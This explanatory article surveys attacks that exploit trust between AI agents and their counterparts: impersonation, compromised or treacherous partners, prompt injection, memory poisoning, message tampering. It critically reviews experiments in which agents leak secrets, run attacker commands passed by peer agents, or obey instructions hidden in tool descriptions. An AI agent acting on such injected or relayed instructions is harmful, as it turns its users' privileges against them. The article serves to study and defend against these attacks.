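# Attacks that exploit trust between AI agents and their established counterparts

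## How AI agents come to trust a counterpart, and how that trust is misused

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, on someone's behalf. For example, it can buy a train ticket and put the trip in a calendar, while a chatbot can only say when the train leaves. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) lists four things such a system does: it takes in instructions and outside data, plans several steps, calls tools or runs code, and updates its memory based on what happened.

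Almost all of an AI agent's work involves a counterpart, which may be a tool, a website, a service, a person or another agent. Agents with recurring work return to the same counterparts and come to rely on them. In behavioral terms, an agent trusts a counterpart to the extent that it acts on what the counterpart sends with fewer checks than it would apply to a stranger. Relationship hijacking is the misuse of trust that an agent already places in a counterpart. If this succeeds, the attacker avoids the checks that a stranger would face.

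### Tools, protocols and other agents

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending a payment. The software around the model gives it a text description of each tool. When the model writes a request to use one, the software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An application (the "host") connects to servers, which offer tools, documents or ready-made prompts. In July, the MCP project reported on its blog that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

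Developers who follow the Model Context Protocol specification should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and must get the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so whoever builds the application decides which servers count as trusted and how carefully the user has to look before agreeing.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard that agents use to find and message one another. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organizations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent that offers services publishes an Agent Card, which describes its identity, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the sending agent sees only the card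 and the task's progress, never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An agent's owner chooses what the card says, and Ghumare remarks that the examples listed under its skills are closer to product copy than to documentation.

Larger systems often have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and routes their messages. In these systems, agents inside the same company are also counterparts to each other.

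### Where the trust sits

In a hypothetical example, a bakery chain uses a purchasing agent to reorder ingredients. For seven months, the agent has bought flour from a mill whose own sales agent quotes prices, takes orders and reports deliveries. This is close to commercial practice. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes an order agent that places orders with outside suppliers' agents, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping and merchant agents that deal with each other over price and fulfilment.

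After seven months of dealing with the mill, a human buyer would know it from experience. The model inside the purchasing agent does not normally change between orders, so the agent's trust must be stored outside the model, in a place an engineer could identify.

The most obvious place to record trust in a counterpart is the agent's instructions, which its operator writes and the model reads at the start of every job. They may name a particular mill as the approved flour supplier, for example. Coding agents take some of their instructions from files stored with the project's code (AGENTS.md is the common standard), so anyone who can edit those files can change which counterparts the agent trusts.

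Trust can also build up within the current session. If the mill's agent has answered nine questions correctly, the model reads those nine answers along with the tenth. A2A labels a conversation with a context ID, which the purchasing agent sends again to resume it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project removed sessions from its protocol in July, but an application that needs continuity can have a tool issue an identifier, which the model passes back on later calls. With either protocol, trust that exists only in the session normally ends with it.

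An agent's trust in a counterpart can last between sessions if the agent records it. Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes that the software searches and feeds back to the model in later sessions. A note might record that the mill's invoices have always been right. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, warns that a corrupted entry can lie dormant and resurface as trusted context long after the exchange that planted it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that buy and pay, adds that such tampering may be hard to spot because the agent's behaviour shifts gradually.

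Saved approvals and credentials usually sit in the software around the model, so they work whether or not the model trusts the mill. When a manager ticks "always allow", the approval stays in force even after the reasons for it are gone. People grant these approvals freely when requests pile up. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes workflows in which five agents turn one operation into five approval cards in a row, until the reviewer clicks "Approve All". The paper presents this as a threat to plan for and does not measure how often it happens. A credential is a password, token or key that lets the purchasing agent log in to the mill's ordering system or pay its bills.

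Some systems boil the history down to a numerical score, a reputation that rises with good dealings and falls with bad ones.

An agent's trust in a counterpart can be held in its instructions, the session, its memory or a saved approval. The first three reach the model as text, so their effect depends on how the model interprets them. With a saved approval, there may be no decision for an attacker to influence, because the software lets the request through once someone has approved it, even if that was months ago.

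### Why language models are easy to mislead

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly follows text from an outside source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. This attack is "indirect" because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that it later reads.

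SQL injection was a similar problem in older software, and engineers solved it. In this attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname. The fix is to send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database can never run the surname as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in its machinery enforces the distinction people make between instructions and data. On this view, there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. Xu and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis, which they call "instruction boundary collapse". They argue that agent software combines material from many sources into a single context, where the model cannot reliably identify where each piece came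 from or how much authority it carries.

Developers try to teach models whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that assigns an authority level to each instruction, including those from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic lists its model Claude's "principals" as the company itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. The mill's agent is none of these, so the purchasing agent should treat its messages as information. The purchasing agent may use a price the mill's agent quotes but has no reason to follow its instructions.

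A ranking like this works only if the model keeps track of who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. Their experiments tested broad roles, such as the user or a tool, rather than familiar trading partners, so applying the result to the mill is an inference, though it seems a fair one. The purchasing agent has rightly acted on messages in a certain format and tone for seven months. A new message in the same format and tone looks like one more of them, whoever wrote it and whatever it asks for, so the agent can mistake a familiar source for one with authority.

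An attacker who exploits an agent's trust does damage through the agent's privileges. Xu and colleagues describe an agent as a deputy that acts with its user's privileges. Security engineers have long known the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The mill, for example, cannot withdraw money from the bakeries' account, but it can trick the purchasing agent into paying it from that account.

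An attacker can also steer an agent's plans by feeding it invented facts, without giving it any instructions, disguised or otherwise. Xu and colleagues treat such false evidence as a separate weakness. If the mill's agent reports a flour shortage that does not exist, the purchasing agent may buy early and at a high price while still following its own instructions.

### Three routes to the same trust

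In impersonation, an attacker poses as a counterpart the agent trusts. The attacker sends the purchasing agent a message that appears to come from the mill's agent and says the mill has changed banks. This exploits the trust the mill earned over seven months of good dealings. The attempt would fail if the purchasing agent could reliably tell the mill's messages from a stranger's.

A compromised counterpart is a genuine one that an attacker has come to control or influence. Here the message about the bank does come from the mill's agent, with its usual address and credentials, so stricter identity checks would not help. The attacker may have broken into the mill's systems, or may only have got the mill's agent to read some text that led it to pass the harm along. The second possibility has no close parallel in older software. The mill's staff may have noticed nothing, and the bakeries' side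 cannot look inside the mill's agent to see what has changed.

In a betrayal, the attacker is the counterpart itself, not an outsider. It behaves well until the agent trusts it, then acts harmfully. The mill's owner may have planned from the start to deliver honestly for half a year and then bill for flour that never left the warehouse, or may have had the idea later, when money was short. Either way, the purchasing agent's records are accurate but misleading, because good conduct on small orders is weak evidence of what the mill will do when a large one is at stake. A planned betrayal is worse because the good conduct is part of the attack, and the more weight an agent gives to past behaviour, the more a patient cheat stands to gain.

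A compromise and a betrayal can look identical to the bakeries at first, because in both cases the message comes from the right agent but its content is wrong. The difference matters when the bakeries decide whether to trust the mill again. The mill may deserve its old standing back if an intruder was responsible and has been removed from its systems, but not if the mill itself cheated. Some cases fall in between, such as when a mill changes hands and the new owner sets its agent to overcharge. The address and the history stay the same, but the party behind them is new.

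### Identity, permission and truth

Authentication establishes who a party is. When the message about the new bank account arrives, the purchasing agent's software might check a digital signature that only the mill could have produced. A2A has supported signed Agent Cards since its first stable version, in March 2026.

Authorization means establishing what a party may do. Suppose the mill's agent sends a request with a valid signature to raise the standing order from forty sacks a week to sixty. The agent is allowed to quote prices, but it has no authority to decide how much flour the bakeries buy, even though it really does represent the mill. Systems that verify identity well can easily omit the authorization check. Mao and colleagues point out that the signatures and account-bound credentials agents often use to recognize each other carry no information about a party's authorization level,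 capabilities or operating policies.

A report can be false even when its sender is genuine and authorised to make it. Suppose the mill's real agent reports that forty sacks went out this morning when the lorry carried thirty. A signature proves who made the report, and the rules allow the mill to make it. Only evidence from outside the conversation, such as a count of the sacks at the loading dock, can reveal the error.

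Most of the safeguards engineers can add to a protocol verify identity. These checks help against impersonation, but a compromised or treacherous mill would pass them all. Limits on what the mill's agent can trigger work better, because they cap the loss even when the agent dealing with the mill misjudges it. They don't prevent a false delivery report that falls within the limits.

### What the literature calls it

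"Relationship hijacking" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The closest existing terms are variants of inter-agent trust exploitation. Nguyen and colleagues sort 193 threats to multi-agent systems into nine categories, including "Trust Exploitation", "Identity and Provenance" and "Memory Poisoning". A single attack on the bakeries could fall under all three. A generative model produced the initial list of some 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified practitioner then reviewed, so the list is better evidence of the vocabulary in use than of which attacks happen. Mao and colleagues make "inter-agent trust" one of five dimensions of security for agents that trade. This covers false identities, manipulated negotiation and collusion, much of which can happen between agents that have never met. Hossain and colleagues describe message injection and impersonation as an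 attack channel that opens once several agents work together.

Research has concentrated on how malicious input reaches a model. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt with prompt injection and other input attacks. The remaining third covered all other topics, including interactions between agents. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by nearly four to one.

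Experiments in this field usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal. Each study defines its own goal. An attack may count as successful in one study as soon as an agent repeats a false claim, and in another only when money is transferred, so the same rate can represent very different amounts of harm.

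## An experiment that varied how much one agent trusts another

An agent that trusts a counterpart checks its messages less, and it may also tell the counterpart more. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by setting how much one agent should trust another and counting how often the first agent gave away confidential information. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who surveyed agent security.) Xu, Qi and colleagues conclude that more trust between agents helps them complete the task but also makes them leak more, which they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. The experiment gives fair support to the claim about leaks but almost none to the claim about completing the task.

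### Custodians and seekers

In each conversation, a custodian agent holds confidential information and a seeker agent asks it for help. In the main example, a project manager's agent asks what a team costs in order to plan the next quarter's budget. A single total would be enough. If the custodian adds names, individual salaries or home addresses, it shares more than the task requires. Xu and colleagues call the least that the task requires Minimum Necessary Information.

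The researchers wrote 19 scenarios: six in a company, seven on a deep-sea archaeology mission and six in a Mars colony. The secret is often a password or an access code. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high). They ran four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and the small Llama-3-8B) in AgentScope, a framework that runs several agents and carries messages between them, then repeated the DeepSeek runs in two other frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph. The agents had no tools, no internet access and no memory of earlier conversations.

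The experiment's 1,488 conversations were spread over 342 combinations of scenario, trust level, model and framework, or just over four per combination on average. The averages over all 19 scenarios are therefore more reliable than the result for any one scenario.

### Over-exposure rate and authorization drift

The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations at a given trust level in which the custodian's final output contains anything beyond the minimum. A rate of 0.42 means this happened in 42% of them.

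Authorization drift measures how much the over-exposure rate changes with trust. It is the variance of the rate across the three trust levels, or the average squared distance from the mean. DeepSeek's rates in AgentScope were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, with a mean of about 0.347 and a drift of 0.0268. Llama's rates have a slightly lower mean, 0.327, but are much more spread out, so its drift is 0.0783. Llama leaked less than DeepSeek at low trust and more than any other model at high trust.

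| Model and framework | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Reported drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.0296 |

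Over-exposure rose with trust in every row. It also depended on the framework. With the same prompts at low trust, DeepSeek leaked about three times as often in AutoGen as in AgentScope.

Drift is a variance, so it is positive whether a custodian leaks more or less as trust rises. Only the rates themselves can provide evidence for the paradox, although Xu and colleagues cite positive drift. Their drift value for LangGraph, 0.0296, also seems to be a mistake, since its three rates give about 0.0093. With the lower figure, LangGraph no longer looks like the framework most sensitive to trust.

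### Trust by instruction

In the published scenarios, a sentence in the custodian's instructions says that it trusts the seeker very much or not at all, so no seeker in the experiment earned its trust. This is realistic in one respect, because operators do something similar when they name a mill as the approved flour supplier. But developers train models to follow their operators' instructions, and a custodian instructed to trust someone completely may take this as permission to share. If it does, part of the extra leakage comes from obedience rather than trust.

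Some scenarios vary the facts as well as the level of trust. In the Mars colony scenario, the low-trust custodian learns that a crew member has misused medical supplies before, while the high-trust custodian learns that the same crew member is a responsible person, so it is good judgement to treat the two requests differently.

A more serious concern is that the set-up may have produced some of the result. Xu and colleagues write that the trust value also adjusts how strictly the custodian refuses and how much detail it gives. If their software loosened those settings directly, they built part of the rise in leaks into the experiment. They do not separate the effect of these settings from the effect of the wording, and they leave logging the settings to future work.

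The scoring is also strict, because sharing any sensitive information can count as over-exposure even when there is a good reason for it. In one company scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee asks for the password to help carry the gold out. Many managers would hand it over. With both DeepSeek and GPT in AgentScope, the custodian never shared it at low trust and always shared it at default and high trust.

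In some scenarios, more trust did not lead to more leaks. In one, an employee falsely claims to be passing on an order from the boss. DeepSeek in AutoGen leaked in 80% of these conversations at low trust and in 40% at default and high trust. In another, the custodian plays a murder-mystery game with an employee who wants the real warehouse password. Trust made no difference there. In AgentScope, DeepSeek leaked every time at all three trust levels and GPT never did. Each scenario had few conversations, so some of this must be noise. The average leak rate still rose with trust in all six combinations of model and framework, which supports the narrower claim that an agent instructed to trust a counterpart usually discloses more to it.

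### Did trust help with the task?

Xu and colleagues report that task success rises with trust. For Llama, they give success rates of about 0.05 at low trust, 0.22 at the middle level and 0.71 at high trust. These are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success plots over-exposure. They define only two metrics, the over-exposure rate and authorization drift, and neither measures whether the seeker's task got done. Without a separate measurement of success, they have no support for saying that it rises with trust or that the defences leave it largely intact.

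*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) already treats the gain in task success as an established finding. It proposes a defence based on trust scores and tests it in a numerical simulation without any language models.

### Urgent requests and impostors

The over-exposure rate was 0.41 and drift was 0.077 when the request was urgent or fell outside the custodian's normal duties. Both were much lower, at 0.20 and 0.028, in overtly malicious scenarios, where the seeker impersonated someone. Xu and colleagues suggest that open signs of hostility make an attack easier to detect. If they are right, an attacker who already has an agent's trust is more likely to succeed with a plausible emergency than with a crude impersonation.

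The low average for impersonation is not very reassuring, because Llama leaked every time at high trust when AgentScope ran the scenario with the boss's false order. Llama didn't leak in that scenario at low or default trust, and GPT and DeepSeek never did.

### Two defences

The researchers tried two defences separately on DeepSeek and Llama. The first, sensitive-information repartitioning, splits the secret among several custodians, and a minimum number of them must contribute before anyone can reconstruct it. The second is a guardian agent, coached in confidentiality and fraud prevention, which reviews what the custodian is about to send and can allow it, trim it, block it or demand verification.

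| Model | Defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Mean exposure | Reported drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek | Repartitioning | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek | Guardian agent | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repartitioning | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.0091 |
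| Llama-3-8B | Guardian agent | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.0128 |

Both defences cut exposure at high trust, by about half on Llama and by a fifth on DeepSeek. At low trust, repartitioning increased exposure on both models and tripled Llama's rate. The guardian agent also raised Llama's low-trust rate, from 0.05 to 0.09, but slightly lowered DeepSeek's. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise under repartitioning to the extra messages needed to split a secret. Their strict scoring counts these messages as slight exposure even when they contain no personal data.

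The paper recommends repartitioning as the main part of a combined defence because it gives the lowest drift, but it does not test that combination. Drift also falls when the low-trust rate rises, and a custodian that leaked every time would have no drift. The guardian agent had lower mean exposure than repartitioning on both models.

### Trust that builds up over time

An agent that has dealt with a mill for seven months relies on a record of those dealings. Several experiments have studied this kind of trust, but none repeats the test with secrets.

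*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what an agent is willing to leave unchecked. Four agents play a series of escape-room games, and each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, one of them must volunteer the complete password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, while a script controls the fourth, including when it gets its puzzle wrong. The models carry a running summary from one game to the next, and Chen compares them with copies of the same model that remember nothing between games.

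When the fourth agent was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Checks per game fell from 4.9 to 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2.8 to 0.4 for GPT-5.1 and from 2.6 to 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4-mini's fell less, from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. These totals include checks on every teammate. Without memory, only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on the fourth agent, so most of the reduction for these two models came from checking copies of themselves less.

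To break the trust that had formed, Chen made the fourth agent fail in games four and five. Opus's checks rose to 2.5 a game and Sonnet's to 2.9, still well below the level without memory. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at the agent that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team.

Recovery depended on when the failures came. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the agent responsible. When the same two failures were four games apart, it aimed 24% at that agent, about the same as with no failures. The total number of checks barely differed, so clustering mainly changed whom Sonnet suspected. This suggests that an attacker would lose less trust by misbehaving occasionally than by misbehaving in a burst. However, the samples were small (ten runs for each pattern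 of failures and five with a reliable partner), and the scripted agent made mistakes but was never hostile.

Chen measured success, which Xu and colleagues did not. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.1 kept an average of 3.80 coins a game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went on checking everything, kept 0.86. Nearly all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But more trust did not always go with more success. GPT-5.4-mini built up little trust and still kept 3.44 coins, more than either Claude model.

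*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trust makes a model easier to persuade. The experiment built trust between two copies of the same model through a short friendly chat, a friendly conversation written in advance, or instructions describing a trusting relationship. One copy then argued against the other's answers to 434 contentious yes/no questions and 1,225 comparisons between political figures, using identical arguments in every condition. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 all changed their answers more often after trust-building. Because friendly chat worked without any instruction to trust, obedience to the operator can't fully explain the leaks that Xu and colleagues saw. This trust wasn't earned either, since small talk is no evidence that an agent is reliable.

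Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a trust questionnaire and had them play investment games for up to $100,000. The three measures agreed poorly, and some correlations were strongly negative. After a friendly chat, for example, DeepSeek became easier to persuade but invested less when the stakes were high. An agent's stated trust in a counterpart is therefore a poor predictor of how it will act.

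Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, came closer to simulating a track record by showing models an invented history of quiz rounds in which a peer had agreed with the model anywhere from never to always. When peers then pushed the most tempting wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept its own correct answer 67.5% of the time when those peers had never agreed with it before and 54.0% of the time when they always had. Trust also made the model more likely to accept correction when it was wrong and its peers were right, which it did 72.5% of the time at full trust, up from 67.1%. Because the history recorded agreement rather than accuracy, a counterpart could build the same record through flattery.

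Smaller models may make little use of a peer's track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models with about three billion parameters five rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap. When peers showed their reasoning, accuracy moved by at most about five percentage points, because the models mostly judged the current answers. This fits Chen's finding that the smaller models formed little trust. Giving the record little weight protects these models against betrayal, but it also means they ignore good evidence about whom to believe.

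Agents can also recognise a bad counterpart but fail to use that knowledge well. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents played 20 negotiation games while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments. The scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. With guidance on how to use the scores, one model, Grok-4.1-Fast, reached deals up to 23 percentage points more often than without trust scores. Random scores with the same guidance brought no significant gain, so scores assigned by a researcher are a poor substitute for scores based on experience. The saboteur obstructed deals from the start, which made it easier to detect than a counterpart that behaves well at first.

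*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) is the study closest to the original question about secrets, but it did not vary trust. It ran thousands of agents on a simulated social network for a simulated month. OpenAI models violated privacy in 45.30% of cases in the simulation, compared with 19.95% on a benchmark with single exchanges, and agents were eight times as likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing a peer do so. Longer contact could partly explain the higher rate, but so could imitation. None of these studies gave an agent a secret, let a counterpart earn its trust through real help, and then had that counterpart ask for the secret.

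## Requests and altered messages from peer agents

An agent may act on a request from a peer agent (another agent working on the same job) even when the two have never dealt with each other. In many systems the peers are part of the set-up, and a model has no particular reason to suspect them. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much difference this makes. They sent models a command that would give an attacker control of the computer, using three routes. In the direct test, the command was in the text a user gave the agent. In the document test, they hid it in a file that the agent searched while answering an innocent question. In the peer test, one agent passed the command to another, which had a tool for running commands. An attack counted as successful if the command ran.

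In the latest version of the paper, 94.4% of 18 models ran the command when it came directly, 83.3% when it came from a document and 100% when it came from a peer agent. In an earlier version, with 17 models, the figures were 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%. Both versions conclude that models are less strict with other agents than with people. The results support this somewhat, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

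### Why the figures rose between versions

The change in models explains little of the rise. Lupinacci and colleagues dropped one model, Llama 3 8B, and added Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini. Among the 16 models in both versions, the number that ran the command rose from 6 to 15 for direct requests, from 9 to 14 for documents and from 13 to 16 for peer agents.

The bigger change was in the number of attempts. The earlier version used one form of the attack. The latest combines two covering messages with three variants of the command and tests each of the six combinations up to three times. It counts a model as vulnerable if any attempt works, so a model that ran the command once counts the same as one that ran it every time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to refuse on all three routes in the earlier version. In the latest, it counts as vulnerable on all three, although it ran the command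 in only one of the six combinations when the request was direct, and in only one when the request came from a document.

The paper's detailed results allow a different count, over all 108 pairings of a model with a combination:

| Route | Earlier version, share of 17 models | Latest version, share of 18 models | Latest version, share of 108 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
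| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the share of models on which the attack ever succeeds is a reasonable measure of exposure. It is a bad measure for comparing the three routes, because it is close to 100% for all of them. Counted by pairing, the peer route's success rate is about seven percentage points higher than the direct route's, compared with a gap of 41 points in the earlier version.

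The earlier figures are also inconsistent. One table shows Llama 3 8B running the command on a direct request, and another shows it refusing. A passage in the discussion gives the three rates as 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6%, which fit a set of 13 models and are presumably left over from a draft.

The choice of scoring rule can change a result even more than this. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) studies a file-management agent that reads records from its memory, some of which falsely claim authority. The same trials give a rate of 1.21% under the scoring rule fixed in advance, 12.9% under a rule chosen afterwards, and 20.2% if any deletion counts.

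### Does the peer route itself make the difference?

The whole seven-point gap comes from four models: Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the command in 6 of 24 pairings when the request was direct and in 18 of 24 when it came from a peer. The other 14 models ran it slightly more often on a direct request (74 of 84 pairings) than on a peer's (70 of 84). Picking out the four most cautious models after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but probably doesn't explain a threefold increase.

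The models that were most careful with a user were much less careful with a fellow agent. Trust in peers would explain this, but so might any of the other differences between the tests.

One difference between the tests is the text around the command. In the direct and document tests, the model saw a covering message that pressed it to act. In the peer test, the receiving agent got only the command, which a cautious model may well find less suspicious than a command that comes with pressure to act. With one of the two covering messages, the four cautious models refused every direct request. Across all 18 models, that message produced 33 successes in 54 direct pairings and 49 in 54 peer pairings. The other message produced more successes directly (47) than through peers (39). If trust in peers were the main cause, the wording should not have so much effect on which route succeeds more often.

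The agents also had different instructions. The receiving agent's operator had told it that other agents would ask it to carry out operations, while the agent in the direct test was told only that requests might contain commands. Both were told to work securely. A model that complies in the peer test is therefore partly doing the job its operator described. The same difficulty arose when Xu, Qi and colleagues created trust by writing it into a custodian's instructions.

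The tests differed even more in the earlier version. In the direct test, the agent was asked to judge whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, but the peer test had no such prompt. A model asked to look for an attack will find one more easily, and this alone could explain much of the gap between 41.2% and 82.4%. The earlier version argues that mutual trust is the only factor that could matter because the agents had the same internal structure throughout, but that doesn't follow, since the prompts and instructions also differed.

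Lupinacci and colleagues showed that a harmful command can succeed when a peer agent sends it, including with models that mostly refuse the same command from a user. That may be all an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to let agents run each other's commands unchecked. But the experiment doesn't establish that models give other agents special trust. A better test of that would keep the model, its instructions and the request the same and change only the sender's label, which Lupinacci and colleagues did not do.

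### The same text in different places

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used the kind of control that the peer experiment lacked, though they compared users with tools and did not test peer agents. They wrote 98 cases, each with a harmful instruction and a made-up reason for following it. For ten open-weight models, they compared how often each model obeyed when the same text appeared in the user's message and when it appeared in material from a tool.

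The Safety Asymmetry Score is the attack success rate through the tool minus the rate through the user's message. If a model follows 40% of the instructions from tools and 60% of those from users, its score is −20 percentage points. A negative score means the model is less likely to follow an instruction because it comes from a tool.

In the simple version of this score, a model can call tools in one condition but not the other, so the difference may reflect what it is able to do. Syed and Yasaei correct for this in their main score by giving the model the same tools in both conditions and using the same automatic check for success. DeepSeek V3 obeyed 45.6% of instructions from tools and 35.0% of those from users when it had no tools, so it appeared to trust tools more than people. Once it had tools in both conditions, it obeyed the user 75.9% of the time, and its score fell from +10.5 to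 −30.3. Just making tools available raised Qwen3 Next 80B's obedience to the user's message from 16.0% to 83.7%. Uncontrolled differences of this size could easily obscure a seven-point gap between a user and a peer.

On the corrected score, seven of the ten models clearly discounted instructions from tools. GLM 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B treated the two sources about equally, and only GPT-OSS 120B clearly favoured the tool, by 10.5 points. The average score was −35.8 for general-purpose models and −11.6 for "agent-native" ones, which developers advertise as trained for tool use. Training a model to work with tools may make it more likely to follow instructions from them. The gap between the two groups remained after adjustment for model size, but ten models is a small sample to generalise from.

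Models also obeyed harmful instructions far more often when the text was in a tool's description than when it was in the tool's output. Agent-native models obeyed 53.3% of those in descriptions and 6.7% of those in outputs, while general-purpose models obeyed 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. This comparison is weaker than the one between tools and users because it sets 50 description cases against 24 separately constructed output cases. Still, the gap is so wide that the position of the text probably contributed to it.

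The implications for peer agents depend on where their messages are placed. When an agent calls another as a tool, it receives the reply as tool output, the position in which these models were hardest to steer. But software often gives the called agent the request in the position of a user's message. The danger in the peer test may therefore come less from trusting a fellow agent than from mistaking it for the user. Neither study tested this inference, but it fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models are poor at tracking who is speaking.

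Syed and Yasaei looked for signs of this inside two of the models by training simple classifiers to tell harmful text from harmless text using the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked well on the kind of source they were trained on, but in the deeper layers of Llama 3.3 70B, and throughout GPT-OSS 120B, they did little better than guessing on the other kind. A detector built from attacks in users' messages might therefore miss the same attack when it comes through a tool. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that internal activity in four open models carried cues about a text's source, but these cues could reflect the text's formatting and position, so they don't show that the model recognises where the text came from.

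The success rates also depend on the test cases. Syed and Yasaei measured rates between 16% and 73% across ten models on their own cases about tool descriptions, but between 1.8% and 20.8% when they ran the same models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on real tools. The models kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.62), so comparisons between models carry over better than the percentages do.

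### Messages altered on the way

In the peer test, one agent passes on something harmful. An attacker who can change messages between two agents doesn't need either agent to do that. Suppose the mill's agent reports that thirty sacks of flour are on the way, and someone changes the number to forty before the report reaches the bakeries' purchasing agent. Neither agent has been hacked, and both may behave as their owners intended. For the purchasing agent, this resembles impersonation, because the altered message carries the mill's name but the mill's agent didn't write it.

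*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which a language model controlled by the attacker intercepts messages between agents and rewrites them to make the system produce harmful output or stop doing its job. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most of the configurations tested. The success rate reached 98.5% in some chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, and 100% on MetaGPT, a framework in which agents play the roles in a software company. He and colleagues used only GPT models, with four communication structures and two real applications.

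*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a subtler kind of tampering. The attacker made small changes over several rounds of conversation, so that each altered message still looked much like the original. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B and wrote code, did research tasks, and answered questions in physics, biology and mathematics. They worked in one of three architectures. In a flat system, three agents discussed the task as equals and a judge picked the final answer. In a chain, three agents spoke in turn. In a hierarchy, messages passed only between a parent agent and its two children.

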